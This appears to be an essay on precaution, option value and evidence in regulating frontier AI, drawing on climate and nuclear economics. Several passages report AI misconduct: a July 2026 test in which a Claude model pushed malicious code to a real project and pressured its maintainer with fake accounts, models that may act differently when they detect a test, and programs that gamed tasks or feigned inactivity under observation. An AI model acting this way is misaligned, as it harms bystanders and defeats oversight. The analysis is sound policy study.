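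That conclusion is too strong, because it assumes the exposure never ends and the yearly risk doesn't fall. If the yearly risk started at 1% and halved every year, the chance of surviving forever would be about 98%. A technology that was dangerous only while it was new might follow this pattern. The arithmetic is a good reason to add up risks over time, but the total depends on how the yearly risk changes.

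Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is an infinite loss, because it continues forever. Multiplying an infinite loss by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. Cost-benefit analysis is then useless, and the only sensible policy is to avoid the risk.

If ruin were infinitely bad, as this argument assumes, a one-in-a-trillion risk of it would be as bad as a 50% risk, since the expected harm of both would be infinite. A government would then have no reason to prefer the safer of two dangerous options. The argument also assumes that the benefits are finite, but if a new technology could prevent some other cause of extinction, such as a large asteroid, its benefit would be infinite by the same reasoning. Humanity's future could be extremely valuable without being infinitely valuable, and then the probabilities would matter again.

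The best part of their proposal is that it applies the precautionary principle only to harm that can spread through a whole system. Crossing the road is dangerous, but one pedestrian's death doesn't cause everyone else's. They also accept small amounts of nuclear power, because the damage from an accident would be mostly local and scientists have studied it extensively. This limit answers much of Sunstein's complaint that the strong version of the principle forbids everything, because most ordinary activities and most of their substitutes cannot ruin the whole world.

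They would severely limit genetically modified crops, however, because the plants can breed with wild relatives and spread beyond anyone's control. They compare the argument that such crops could prevent famine to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money. They also point to other remedies for hunger and malnutrition, such as adding vitamins to ordinary food. But if the crops carry no real risk of ruin, the comparison with Russian roulette fails, and refusing them could cost lives.

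### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion using the standard economic theory of choice under risk. His paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) is about fat-tailed risks, for which the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome becomes more extreme. Wealth has fat tails, so a few people are many thousands of times richer than average, whereas height has thin tails and nobody is ten times as tall as average.

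His central claim is that ignorance makes tails fatter. Suppose the size of a loss follows a bell curve, which has thin tails, but nobody knows how wide the curve is. Scientists have to estimate its width from a limited number of observations, which can't rule out a very wide curve. Once they take this into account, their best forecast has fat tails. More data helps them estimate the middle of the curve, but extreme events are so rare that the data contains few or none of them.

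Weitzman combined this with the common assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, without any upper limit. As a disaster gets worse, the value of an extra dollar to the survivors rises faster than the disaster's probability falls. His result, called the dismal theorem, is that the expected value of a guaranteed dollar in the future is infinite, so society should apparently give up almost everything it has to secure one.

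Weitzman knew that nobody would accept an infinite answer, so he set a limit on how bad a catastrophe could be. The limit depends on how much people value the survival of civilisation, which he expressed per person as a multiple of consumption. If that multiple is *λ* and the probability of the catastrophe is *p*, the share of its consumption that society should be willing to pay to remove the risk is, in his numerical example,

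*pλ* / (1 + *pλ*).

The table uses a 0.5% risk. Weitzman gives the result for 1,000, and the other two follow from the same equations.

| Value of civilisation per person | Share of consumption worth paying to remove the risk |
|---|---|
| 100 times consumption | 33% |
| 1,000 times consumption | 83% |
| 10,000 times consumption | 98% |

Economists use a multiple of about 100 for an ordinary human life. Weitzman thought that the figure for civilisation should be much higher but that nobody knew how much. The answer is no longer infinite, but it still depends mostly on a number that somebody has to guess. Weitzman called the theorem a "generalized precautionary principle" and wanted economists who ignored extreme outcomes to justify doing so, but he did not claim to know how much caution the theorem warranted.

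William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) illustrates the issue with building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners who consider only earthquakes that happen once a century might forbid building within 100 metres of the fault. As they include rarer and stronger earthquakes, that distance might increase a little and then stop growing. If the dismal theorem applied, the distance would keep growing, to 200 metres, 400 metres, then a kilometre, and the planners would never reach a best distance.

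In Nordhaus's simplified version, *k* measures how quickly the probability of a disaster falls as consumption approaches zero, and *α* measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar rises. The expected value of an extra dollar is finite if *k* + 1 is greater than *α*. Fat tails therefore make it infinite only if they are very fat or people are very averse to risk.

Nordhaus thought the assumption about welfare was unrealistic in any case. Suppose a killer asteroid might hit the earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's original assumption, society should pay even if the probability of impact had a million zeros after the decimal point. Real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive. Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem leaves out policies. If nothing could stop the very worst asteroids, their probability would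 not affect what society should do.

Nordhaus then looked for evidence of very fat tails. Weitzman had averaged the extreme estimates of 22 climate studies to get a 1% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by more than 10°C. He raised this to 20°C to allow for gases escaping from thawing soils. Nordhaus objected that averaging the extremes exaggerates the uncertainty, because combining partly independent studies should narrow it. He derived an upper limit of about 12°C from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice data. He also studied the worst falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, which suggested that *k* was between 2 and 4. With *k* at 3, the theorem would apply only if *α* were at least 4, but Weitzman preferred a value of 2.

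The limit on warming is a strong reply, because physical evidence can exclude outcomes that statistics alone cannot. The economic record is weaker evidence, because it consists of countries that could trade with the rest of the world and get help from it, and a global collapse would leave nobody to provide either. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technical details of the theorem. The basic idea survives Nordhaus's criticism. Nordhaus agreed that extreme outcomes can matter a great deal, though he had found no case in which they made cost-benefit analysis impossible.

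Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among a few other possible catastrophes, although he worried about them less than about the climate. He was also much less worried than Taleb and colleagues about genetically modified crops. He argued that natural selection has already tested countless mutations, so genes chosen to suit farmers are unlikely to help a plant take over in the wild. Taleb and colleagues deny that biological expertise settles the question, arguing that a probability theorist can analyse roulette without being a carpenter. But the theorist still has to know how many slots the wheel has. Similarly, the mathematics of extreme losses gives a reason to pay attention to a possible catastrophe, but only knowledge of the activity can show whether it could cause one.

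### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Gardiner's conditions about probability and the worst outcome fit frontier AI well. Human extinction is clearly unacceptable. Experts' estimates of its likelihood differ enormously, and experts dispute whether such estimates mean anything. The threat also seems realistic, given 2026 reports of models that their developers found hard to contain.

His condition about gains is much harder to meet. Stabilising the climate mostly means paying more for energy, but restricting AI could delay new medicines by decades. The size of these benefits is also uncertain, but some of them would be lives saved, and no decent government could care little about those. Sunstein likewise warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth.

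The law professor Matthew Tokson nevertheless thinks that AI is a prime example of a technology to which governments should apply maximin. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), he imagines scientists who warn an American agency that a new technology could do enormous harm but can't say precisely how likely this is. It would be strange for the agency to do nothing until they could give a precise probability. He argues that governments already act on risks they can only estimate, such as those of pandemics and climate change, and should do the same for AI.

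This is a good answer to people who think that unknown probabilities justify inaction, but it doesn't deal with the gains. Tokson concedes that regulation could be unjustified if the innovation lost probably outweighed the harm prevented. A strict follower of maximin could not say this, because the rule disregards the likelihood and size of benefits. Tokson's position is closer to a rough cost-benefit analysis that gives serious weight to the worst case.

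He also argues that experts can estimate the risk of extinction by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it, such as the development of AI far more capable than people and the failure to align it with human interests. But if such estimates are reliable, governments hardly need maximin. Tokson reports that most AI experts put the risk of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. At 10%, the $20 billion rule in the earlier example would prevent expected losses of ten times its cost, even if the catastrophe cost only $10 trillion.

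Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) address the problem of lost benefits in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, although they don't think a large AI calamity is likely. They note that many of AI's benefits bring harms with them, as when economic growth comes from replacing workers. This is true of some benefits but not of a cure for cancer. They also argue that human life is already extremely valuable and that people will keep innovating without highly capable AI. On this view, caution mostly delays the benefits, while extinction would end them permanently. That is a strong argument for humanity as a whole, but someone who dies waiting for a cure loses the benefit permanently too.

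Arbel and colleagues also argue that a government could relax its rules in an emergency, for example if it needed powerful AI to stop an asteroid or a deadly pandemic. This matters for maximin because if restricting AI could itself lead to extinction, both options have the same worst outcome and the rule no longer favours caution. But a country may not be able to develop in a few months the technology it has spent years holding back. Arbel and colleagues reply that a small improvement in readiness for uncertain dangers can't justify having no regulation at all. They also believe there is a moral duty to err on the side of caution, though people who think slower progress would lead to many deaths will disagree about which option is the cautious one.

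Their most convincing point is that they ask whether particular rules would be better than almost no regulation, rather than proposing to ban AI. Society then gives up only what it loses under each rule, not everything AI might achieve. A safety test that delays a model by a week sacrifices far less than a ten-year pause.

But even a week's delay might lead to deaths, so Gardiner's condition, taken literally, still fails. Sunstein's comparison works better, and it leads back to break-even analysis. Suppose again that better AI would save a million lives a year, and that extinction would kill the eight billion people now alive. Dividing the lives lost through delay by eight billion gives the reduction in extinction risk that would make the delay worthwhile.

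| Delay | Lives lost through the delay | Reduction in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| One week | About 19,000 | About 1 in 400,000 |
| Six months | 500,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Ten years | 10 million | 1 in 800 |

Counting future generations would make the required reductions smaller, and counting AI's other benefits would make them larger. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is close to 10% will find even the last figure easy to reach, provided the delay gives researchers time to make AI safer. On the table's figures, someone who thinks the risk is one in a million will reject even the one-week delay, because a delay can't remove more risk than there is. A delay in one country could also increase the risk if it let a less careful developer elsewhere take the lead.

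## Should governments wait for better evidence before they regulate?

Delaying a technology gives researchers time to make it safer and to find out whether it was dangerous to begin with. Both sides of the dispute over precaution argue for waiting for better evidence. Opponents of a new rule want the government to wait before it restricts anyone, while supporters want the company to wait before it goes ahead. Economists have worked out that whether waiting is worthwhile depends mostly on which mistakes people can undo and whether they will learn anything in the meantime.

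### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version. A government can develop a piece of land now, develop it later or leave it alone. It doesn't yet know how much the land is worth in its natural state, but it will know by the time it could develop later. That knowledge can change its decision only if it hasn't already built on the land. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, left it out by replacing uncertain future benefits with their average.

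Suppose a new activity would last for two periods and is worth 10 to society in each of them if it is safe. If it is dangerous, it causes a loss of 200 that nobody can undo, whenever it starts. Scientists will find out which it is by the end of the first period. If the chance of danger is *p*, allowing the activity at once is worth

20(1 − *p*) − 200*p*

on average. Waiting for the scientists is worth 10(1 − *p*), because the government gives up the first period's benefit and then allows the activity only if it is safe. Allowing it at once is therefore better only if 10(1 − *p*) is greater than 200*p*, which means that *p* must be below 10/210, or about 4.8%.

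An official who left the scientists out of the calculation would compare immediate permission with a permanent ban, which has a value of zero, and would allow the activity at any risk up to 9.1%. If the risk is between 4.8% and 9.1%, the activity passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the government should still wait.

| Chance of danger | Allow at once | Wait and learn the truth | Wait and learn nothing |
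|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15.6 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| 6% | 6.8 | 9.4 | 0 |
| 12% | −6.4 | 8.8 | 0 |

In the last column, the government learns nothing before the second period and then makes the best choice it can. At 2% it allows the activity a period late, and at the higher risks it keeps the ban. Waiting without learning never beats the better of immediate permission and a permanent ban. Fisher makes the same general point, that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker expects to learn something. A moratorium without a research programme forgoes the activity's benefits while it lasts and gains nothing in return, unless the delay reduces the danger in some other way.

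It is also easy to confuse option value, which is the value of the information gained by waiting, with the overall advantage of waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected the economist A. Myrick Freeman for this mistake. In the 2% row, learning makes a delay worth 4 more, so the option value is 4, but allowing the activity at once is still better by 5.8. The government should weigh irreversibility with the other disadvantages, and sometimes it should allow the activity anyway.

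If the activity would last for 20 periods instead of two, the official who ignores the scientists would allow it even at a risk of almost 50%, because the total benefit is so large. But waiting still gives up only one period's benefit, so the correct limit is still 4.8%. Very large long-run benefits are therefore a good reason not to ban a technology forever, but a much weaker reason to allow it before better evidence arrives.

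Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, turned this reasoning into what he called the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should give up some benefit now to keep the option of preventing it later. In the example, at a 6% risk, society gives up a benefit of 9.4 in the first period to keep that option, which saves an expected loss of 12.

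### When waiting is a bad bargain

The limit of 4.8% depends on convenient assumptions, above all that the scientists are quick and never wrong. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Allow at once if the chance of danger is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 4.8% |
| Scientists need five periods, and the activity would last longer than that | 20% |
| Their test misses half of all dangerous activities | 9.1% |
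| A one-period ban destroys half of the later benefit | 7.0% |
| The government can never lift a ban | 9.1% |
| The loss is 2,000 instead of 200 | 0.5% |

The case for delaying an activity is weaker when the science is slow or unreliable. Anyone who proposes delaying an activity or its regulation should therefore be able to say what researchers will probably learn during the delay, and roughly when.

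The two rows about bans matter because restrictions can be irreversible too. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis notes that both the benefits and the costs of a policy may be impossible to recover. A factory that installs an expensive filter can't get its money back if the pollutant turns out to be harmless. A research team that disbands because of a moratorium may never reassemble, and an agency may go on defending a ban after the reasons for it have disappeared. A temporary ban that is certain to become permanent has no option value. An expiry date, after which the legislature has to vote again, would make the restriction easier to reverse and so strengthen the case for it.

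Sometimes people can learn about an activity only by trying it. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company must drill to find out whether there is enough oil to be worth extracting. They agree that this favours some development, but they ask how much development the learning requires. They also point out that the uncertainty is often about environmental damage, which scientists can study without any development. For example, biologists can test wild plants for medicinal uses while the forest is still standing.

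Suppose that only a trial can reveal the truth in the worked example, and that a trial at one-twentieth of full scale is enough. If the damage shrinks in proportion, the trial and what follows are worth 9.3 at a 6% risk, nearly as much as waiting for scientists who need no trial. But if even a small trial could cause the whole loss of 200, the value falls to −2.1, which is worse than either a permanent ban or full permission. Small trials are therefore an excellent way to learn about dangers that shrink with the scale of the trial, but they are a terrible way to study a pathogen that might escape.

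Many decisions are also about how much of something to allow, and the theory's conclusions about these are less certain. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, imagined a society that consumes a substance that may prove toxic. The damage depends on the total consumed over two periods, as warming depends on accumulated carbon dioxide. They asked whether people who expect better science in the second period should consume less in the first.

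The prospect of better evidence has two opposing effects on how cautious people are now. People who will be able to adjust to the scientists' findings can expect to be better off in the future, so they have less reason to hold back now. But their later exposure will also vary more, since they will consume a lot after good news and little after bad news, and prudent people give up something in the present to prepare for a more variable future. Gollier and colleagues proved that, for several kinds of risk and preference, the second effect outweighs the first only if a measure of prudence is more than twice a measure of risk aversion.

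In the most common economic models, this condition depends on a single number, the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar rises when consumption falls by 1%. Expecting to learn is a reason to consume less now only if that number is below 1. In an example that set it at 0.5, good information cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when nobody could remove the substance faster than it decayed. With the number at 2, the value Weitzman preferred in his work on climate catastrophe, information increased early consumption unless irreversibility prevented the increase. Published estimates of the number ranged from 0.1 to 100.

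Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that the condition is sufficient for caution but not necessary, and that genuine exceptions are special cases that probably matter little in practice. The two sides are partly answering different questions, because Gollier and colleagues looked for a condition under which every possible improvement in knowledge would justify caution, and a particular improvement can justify it even when that condition fails. Regardless of this dispute, the 1974 result holds for yes-or-no decisions in which people can learn without going ahead. It therefore applies better to licensing one reactor than to deciding how fast an entire industry should grow.

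### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that early in a technology's life, people could control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). For example, a city could have been laid out differently in 1910, when nobody knew what car traffic would do to it.

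*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that knowledge about new technologies comes late because they are still changing, and their effects become visible only as companies build products, sell them widely and make other people depend on them. Each step that reveals these effects also makes the technology harder to withdraw. Many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely, according to research cited in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026). Legislatures are also slow, which lawyers call the pacing problem.

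A government can accept more risk if it can stop an activity after harm appears. Suppose that the dangerous activity in the worked example does only a tenth of its damage in the first period, and that the government can then see the harm and stop it. The loss falls from 200 to 20, and the government should allow the activity at once at any risk up to 33%. If nobody can stop the activity because businesses and hospitals have come to depend on it, the limit returns to 4.8%. Similarly, once a developer has published an AI model's weights, nobody can collect all the copies.

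Collingridge never thought the dilemma insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes, though writers often cite it as if it had no solution. He wanted societies to choose technologies that are easy to correct. According to Genus and Stirling, he also recommended keeping several technical options available, designing systems that tolerate errors and making experts less dogmatic. An electricity supply from many small plants leaves more choices open than one that depends on a few huge ones. Similarly, a regulator can withdraw a faulty AI model more easily if the hospitals using it can switch suppliers or work without AI for a day.

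This advice is useful even to a government that has no idea how likely a catastrophe is. But it relies on correcting mistakes, so it does little about a disaster that comes without warning and leaves no chance to correct them. In that case, a government still has to judge from weak evidence whether the danger is large enough to act on.

### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can reliably estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They accept that forecasters may publish whatever estimates they like, but they object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of those estimates. They argue that a government must explain its reasons to the people it restricts, and they find no reasoning that justifies the estimates.

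Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster might persuade a sceptic. An insurer estimates the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no reference class. People have tried using extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these tells us whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid without having seen one hit, because they have data on thousands of small impacts and a physical theory that relates size to frequency. AI researchers have no such theory, so forecasters are left with personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

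These judgments differ greatly. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records tried to change one another's minds about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Lower quarter of estimates ends at | Median | Upper quarter begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
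| Skilled forecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid those who persuaded others. The difference between the groups' estimates could easily decide a policy. In the worked example, with a loss of 2,000, the government should allow the activity if it uses the forecasters' median estimate and wait if it uses the experts'.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against settling the matter by trusting whichever group has the better forecasting record, because a record of predicting elections shows little about skill at predicting extinction, and ordinary scoring can't detect people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. A judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to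 be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster got the better score.

The figures are so large partly because the scoring averages over every kind of event, and the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred. A judge who looked separately at events given a 1% chance would catch a gross exaggeration much sooner. If a forecaster had given 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none had happened, those estimates would look doubtful, since a true 1% risk would produce that result only about one time in 20. Skill with rare events is therefore easier to measure than the essay suggests. But extinction by AI would still lack a reference class, because those 300 events would be unlike it.

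The essay also gives reasons to expect exaggerated estimates of the risk. People who think that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under some scoring rules, a forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens receives an unlimited penalty, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose a higher figure. Narayanan and Kapoor don't examine reasons for underestimates in the same detail, because they place the burden of justification on people who want to restrict freedom. Someone who places it on the developers would investigate why estimates might be too low.

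Philip Tetlock, who helped to organise the tournament, answers the point about reference classes by arguing that even events which look unique belong to wider groups. No country had left the euro by 2015, but a Greek exit would also have been a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for geopolitics, and largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander that giving probabilities to unique events is legitimate in principle. But they think extinction by AI is so much further from anything on record that the method does not work.

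Tokson tries to close that gap by finding a precedent for each step whose probability he would multiply. His precedents for superhuman AI are games and other narrow tasks at which machines already beat people. His precedents for a failure to align it with human interests are a program that learned to sort data by deleting it and another that pretended to be inactive when researchers were watching. For the final step, he notes that other species have gone extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet.

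His method is a good way to find out where people disagree, but it doesn't reduce the disagreement. If each of three steps has a probability between 10% and 50%, their product can be anything from 0.1% to 12.5%. The precedents also support some steps better than others. There is plenty of evidence that AI systems sometimes pursue goals their makers did not intend, but the extinction of the dodo is weak evidence of what software would do to people.

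Tokson is more persuasive about the standard of justification. Narayanan and Kapoor demand grounds that no reasonable person could reject, and he answers that this standard would invalidate a huge share of existing law. They do seem to hold AI policy to a stricter standard than anyone applies to pandemic planning or interest rates. Officials can instead be open about the dispute and choose measures that are easy to withdraw if they prove wrong.

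Uncertainty also weakens some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own conclusions. They write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. As a reader pointed out in the comments, this is also a forecast without a reference class. The objection does not apply to their more cautious advice, which is that governments should adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), develops this advice into a strategy of resilience, which means limiting the damage from failures and misuse whatever their cause. It also argues that governments should make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself.

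### Who gathers the evidence?

Much of the AI debate is now framed in terms of evidence-based policy. The case for this approach is that rules aimed at a harm people understand are more likely to prevent it, and that officials can explain such rules to the people they burden. For example, a developer that must stop sharing its models openly is entitled to ask what that will achieve.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell accept that evidence is indispensable but warn against demanding too much of it before acting. They argue that a high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect the harms that are hardest to study, and that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose that governments start with rules that help them identify and study the risks of AI, and they list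 15 goals for such rules.

This is a sensible way to avoid waiting without learning. Governments have to seek out evidence about AI because the developers own the models, run most of the tests and decide what to publish. A government that says it is waiting for evidence but does nothing to obtain any is in the last column of the first table. However, the argument doesn't show how much evidence would justify a costly restriction. A developer could also accept every reporting duty on the list and still oppose any limit on what it builds.

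The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, except that AI systems can change substantially in the time it takes to study them.

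Some of the evidence is now quite concrete. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

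The replays make this much better evidence than an anecdote. They are evidence against the explanation that the model attacked only because it thought the target was imaginary, and they suggest that a model's answers about right and wrong are a poor guide to what it will do. In Tokson's scheme, the incident supports the step about misalignment but adds little to the estimates of the other steps, because attacking one software project is very far from disabling a civilisation. The testers had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards and turned on its internet access, as Anthropic noted in its assessment that month, so the rate of attacks doesn't show how often the public version would behave this way.

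Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, and they more often remarked that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, or they may have become better at recognising a test. These explanations have opposite implications for safety, and the second would weaken the case for waiting, because the theory of option value assumes that people know more in the second period than in the first. If models increasingly behave differently when they detect a test, the quality of the evidence could fall as the stakes rise. In the worked example, a test that misses half of all dangerous activities nearly doubled the risk at which waiting stopped being worthwhile. A test that misses nearly all of them would leave little reason to wait for its results.

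### Preparing to act

Two proposals from 2026 aim to avoid both premature rules and idle waiting. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend a great deal on the ability to regulate later. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody knows what its main dangers will be. They also assume that governments will eventually have to oversee a technology with major military uses, and that building competent institutions takes years. If these assumptions are true, a government that starts preparing only when the danger is obvious will either act too late or regulate badly in a panic.

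Their programme begins with developers reporting test results and security measures to a government office that can keep secrets, and publishing less sensitive material. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Independent auditors would later check whether developers keep their own safety promises. Employees who warn the government about a serious danger would be protected from dismissal even if their employer had broken no law, which matters because few laws apply to the industry.

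Winter and Bullock also want rules that officials can revise quickly. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than the legislature could have passed a new law. Legislators could also write conditional rules, which take effect only if a specified event occurs, such as a model showing dangerous capabilities in a test. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that giving officials so much discretion over the rules makes them less accountable to voters, but they consider the tradeoff worthwhile.

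The proposal is attractive because it costs mostly public money and leaves later governments free to choose. It follows the logic of option value closely, with the important exception that the activity goes ahead in the meantime. In the worked example, preparation is extremely valuable if the government can stop a dangerous activity after a tenth of the damage, because the limit for permission rises to 33%. If the whole loss comes at once, preparation helps only if the agency detects the danger beforehand and has the power and the will to stop a product that has not yet hurt anyone.

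Winter and Bullock are less convincing when they reject stricter precaution. They argue that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. But nobody would be left to record a technology that killed everyone, so this history justifies optimism about ordinary harms much more than about extinction. They also object that authoritarian states would keep developing AI and that AI might prevent other catastrophes. Both objections are reasonable, but neither is better supported by evidence than the risks it is supposed to offset.

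In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), a chartered engineer who writes as "prof serious" goes further in tying rules to observed problems and warns against regulating for "speculative harms". A publicised fear can become a fixed rule before anyone understands how the harm would occur, and the rule may then prevent the experiments that would have resolved the uncertainty used to justify it. Engineers may also design their systems around a rule, so that its effects last long after a legislature repeals it. Large companies may welcome restrictions that keep smaller rivals out.

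The alternative is an observatory with the technical expertise and data to monitor how people use AI, which could directly alert agencies that can quickly order changes or restrict a use. Because prof serious counts test results and near misses as evidence, the agencies could act before anyone suffers, which makes the view much more defensible than waiting for victims. The July 2026 incident would qualify because it was a near miss with a real target and a known mechanism. The risk of extinction would qualify only if researchers could show a credible technical route to it.

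Both proposals would have governments collect incident reports and hire people who understand them, which a government could do without deciding who is right about extinction. Winter and Bullock would also write some rules before the harm appears and leave them dormant until a trigger is met, while prof serious would let rules develop with experience. Setting the trigger in advance helps because officials who must decide what counts as dangerous only after a popular product is on the market will face strong pressure to find it safe. But governments may choose the wrong trigger, such as a threshold based on training costs, which would have missed DeepSeek.

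Neither plan is much use against a danger that gives no warning. Whether AI presents such a danger is uncertain, and an observatory can record small failures without revealing whether a large one would look similar. A regulator who thinks warnings are likely can rely on preparation and close observation for now. One who thinks the first serious failure could be impossible to recover from has a reason to make developers prove that the most capable models are safe before training or releasing them, and to accept that some of the delay will turn out to be unnecessary.

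## What have precaution and its absence cost in the past?

Governments have restricted things that were worth their risks and permitted things that went on killing people for decades after the first warning. Researchers have estimated the effects of several of these decisions. Each estimate depends on a guess about what would have happened if the government had chosen differently, and most disputes over these estimates are about that guess.

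### Closing reactors after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within days and the last in April 2023, although the reactors themselves had not changed.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the output of the ten reactors that had closed by 2017. They had hourly records for individual power plants only from 2015, so they trained an algorithm on about 4.5 million of these records to predict each plant's output from demand, weather, fuel prices and the plant's characteristics. They then used it to compare two simulations of every hour from 2010 to 2017, one in which the reactors closed on their actual dates and one in which they kept running at an average of 80% of capacity,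 leaving less demand for the other plants to meet.

Jarvis and colleagues estimated that Germany's nuclear phase-out cost about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. According to the Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*, they estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year among German residents and valued each life at $7.9 million, or about $8.7 billion in total. Another $1.8 billion came from 36 million tons of carbon dioxide. The later journal version gave a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from pollution.

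The death toll is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the predicted pollution by other researchers' estimates of how deadly it is. The algorithm predicted annual output well, but the method gives no standard errors. The main weakness is that the calculation holds nearly everything else fixed. Germany's renewable capacity more than doubled between 2010 and 2017, and in the model this growth would have happened even without the closures. If the closures helped to cause it, clean power replaced some of the lost nuclear output and the closures did less harm than estimated.

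Even so, the closures seem hard to justify. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had two very severe accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, so ten reactors might have one every thousand years. At that rate, an accident would have to cost €3 trillion to €8 trillion to justify the yearly cost of closing them. The Japanese government's estimates for Fukushima are below €200 billion. Two accidents are a poor basis for a rate, and much of Germany is more densely populated than the land around Fukushima, but these figures would have to be wrong by a factor of more than ten for the closures to be worthwhile. The German government could have closed coal plants first. Instead, it reduced the risk of a nuclear accident and left people breathing pollution from coal, as one would expect from Sunstein's argument about nuclear power and coal.

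In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi studied what happened when Japan's other nuclear reactors stopped after the Fukushima accident and utilities bought fossil fuels instead. Electricity prices rose, especially in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power, and people used less electricity. Deaths then increased during very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which have 28% of Japan's population.

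Researchers concluded that Japan's nuclear shutdown after the Fukushima accident had killed more people than the accident. The Cato Institute's summary of the research, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, gives 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. Together these exceed the estimated deaths from the shutdown in the cities studied, so the conclusion holds only if that estimate is extended to the whole country, which would give about 4,600 deaths. The extended estimate is still higher than the more than 2,300 deaths that officials in Fukushima Prefecture have since attributed to the aftermath of the disaster, which include some among people who fled the tsunami.

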